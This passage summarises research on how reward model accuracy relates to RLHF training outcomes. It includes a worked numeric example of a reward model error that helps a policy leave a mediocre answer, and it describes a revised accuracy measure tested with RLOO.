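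*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) had already found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* compared reward models of 7B to 72B and also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't always lead to a better chat score.

Some reward model errors may even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that often gives a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one. Suppose that 30% of the time it gives a mediocre answer with a reward of 0.8, 1% of the time an excellent answer with a reward of 1, and otherwise a bad answer with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the push towards the mediocre answer is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, and the push towards the excellent one is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy will settle on the mediocre answer and may stay there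 for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer gets a positive push. A larger policy that already gives excellent answers more often would benefit less from such an error.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to improve the accuracy measure. Their version does not penalize a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the worse response below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to reinforce that response. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies of 1B to 3B parameters, again using RLOO. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4.
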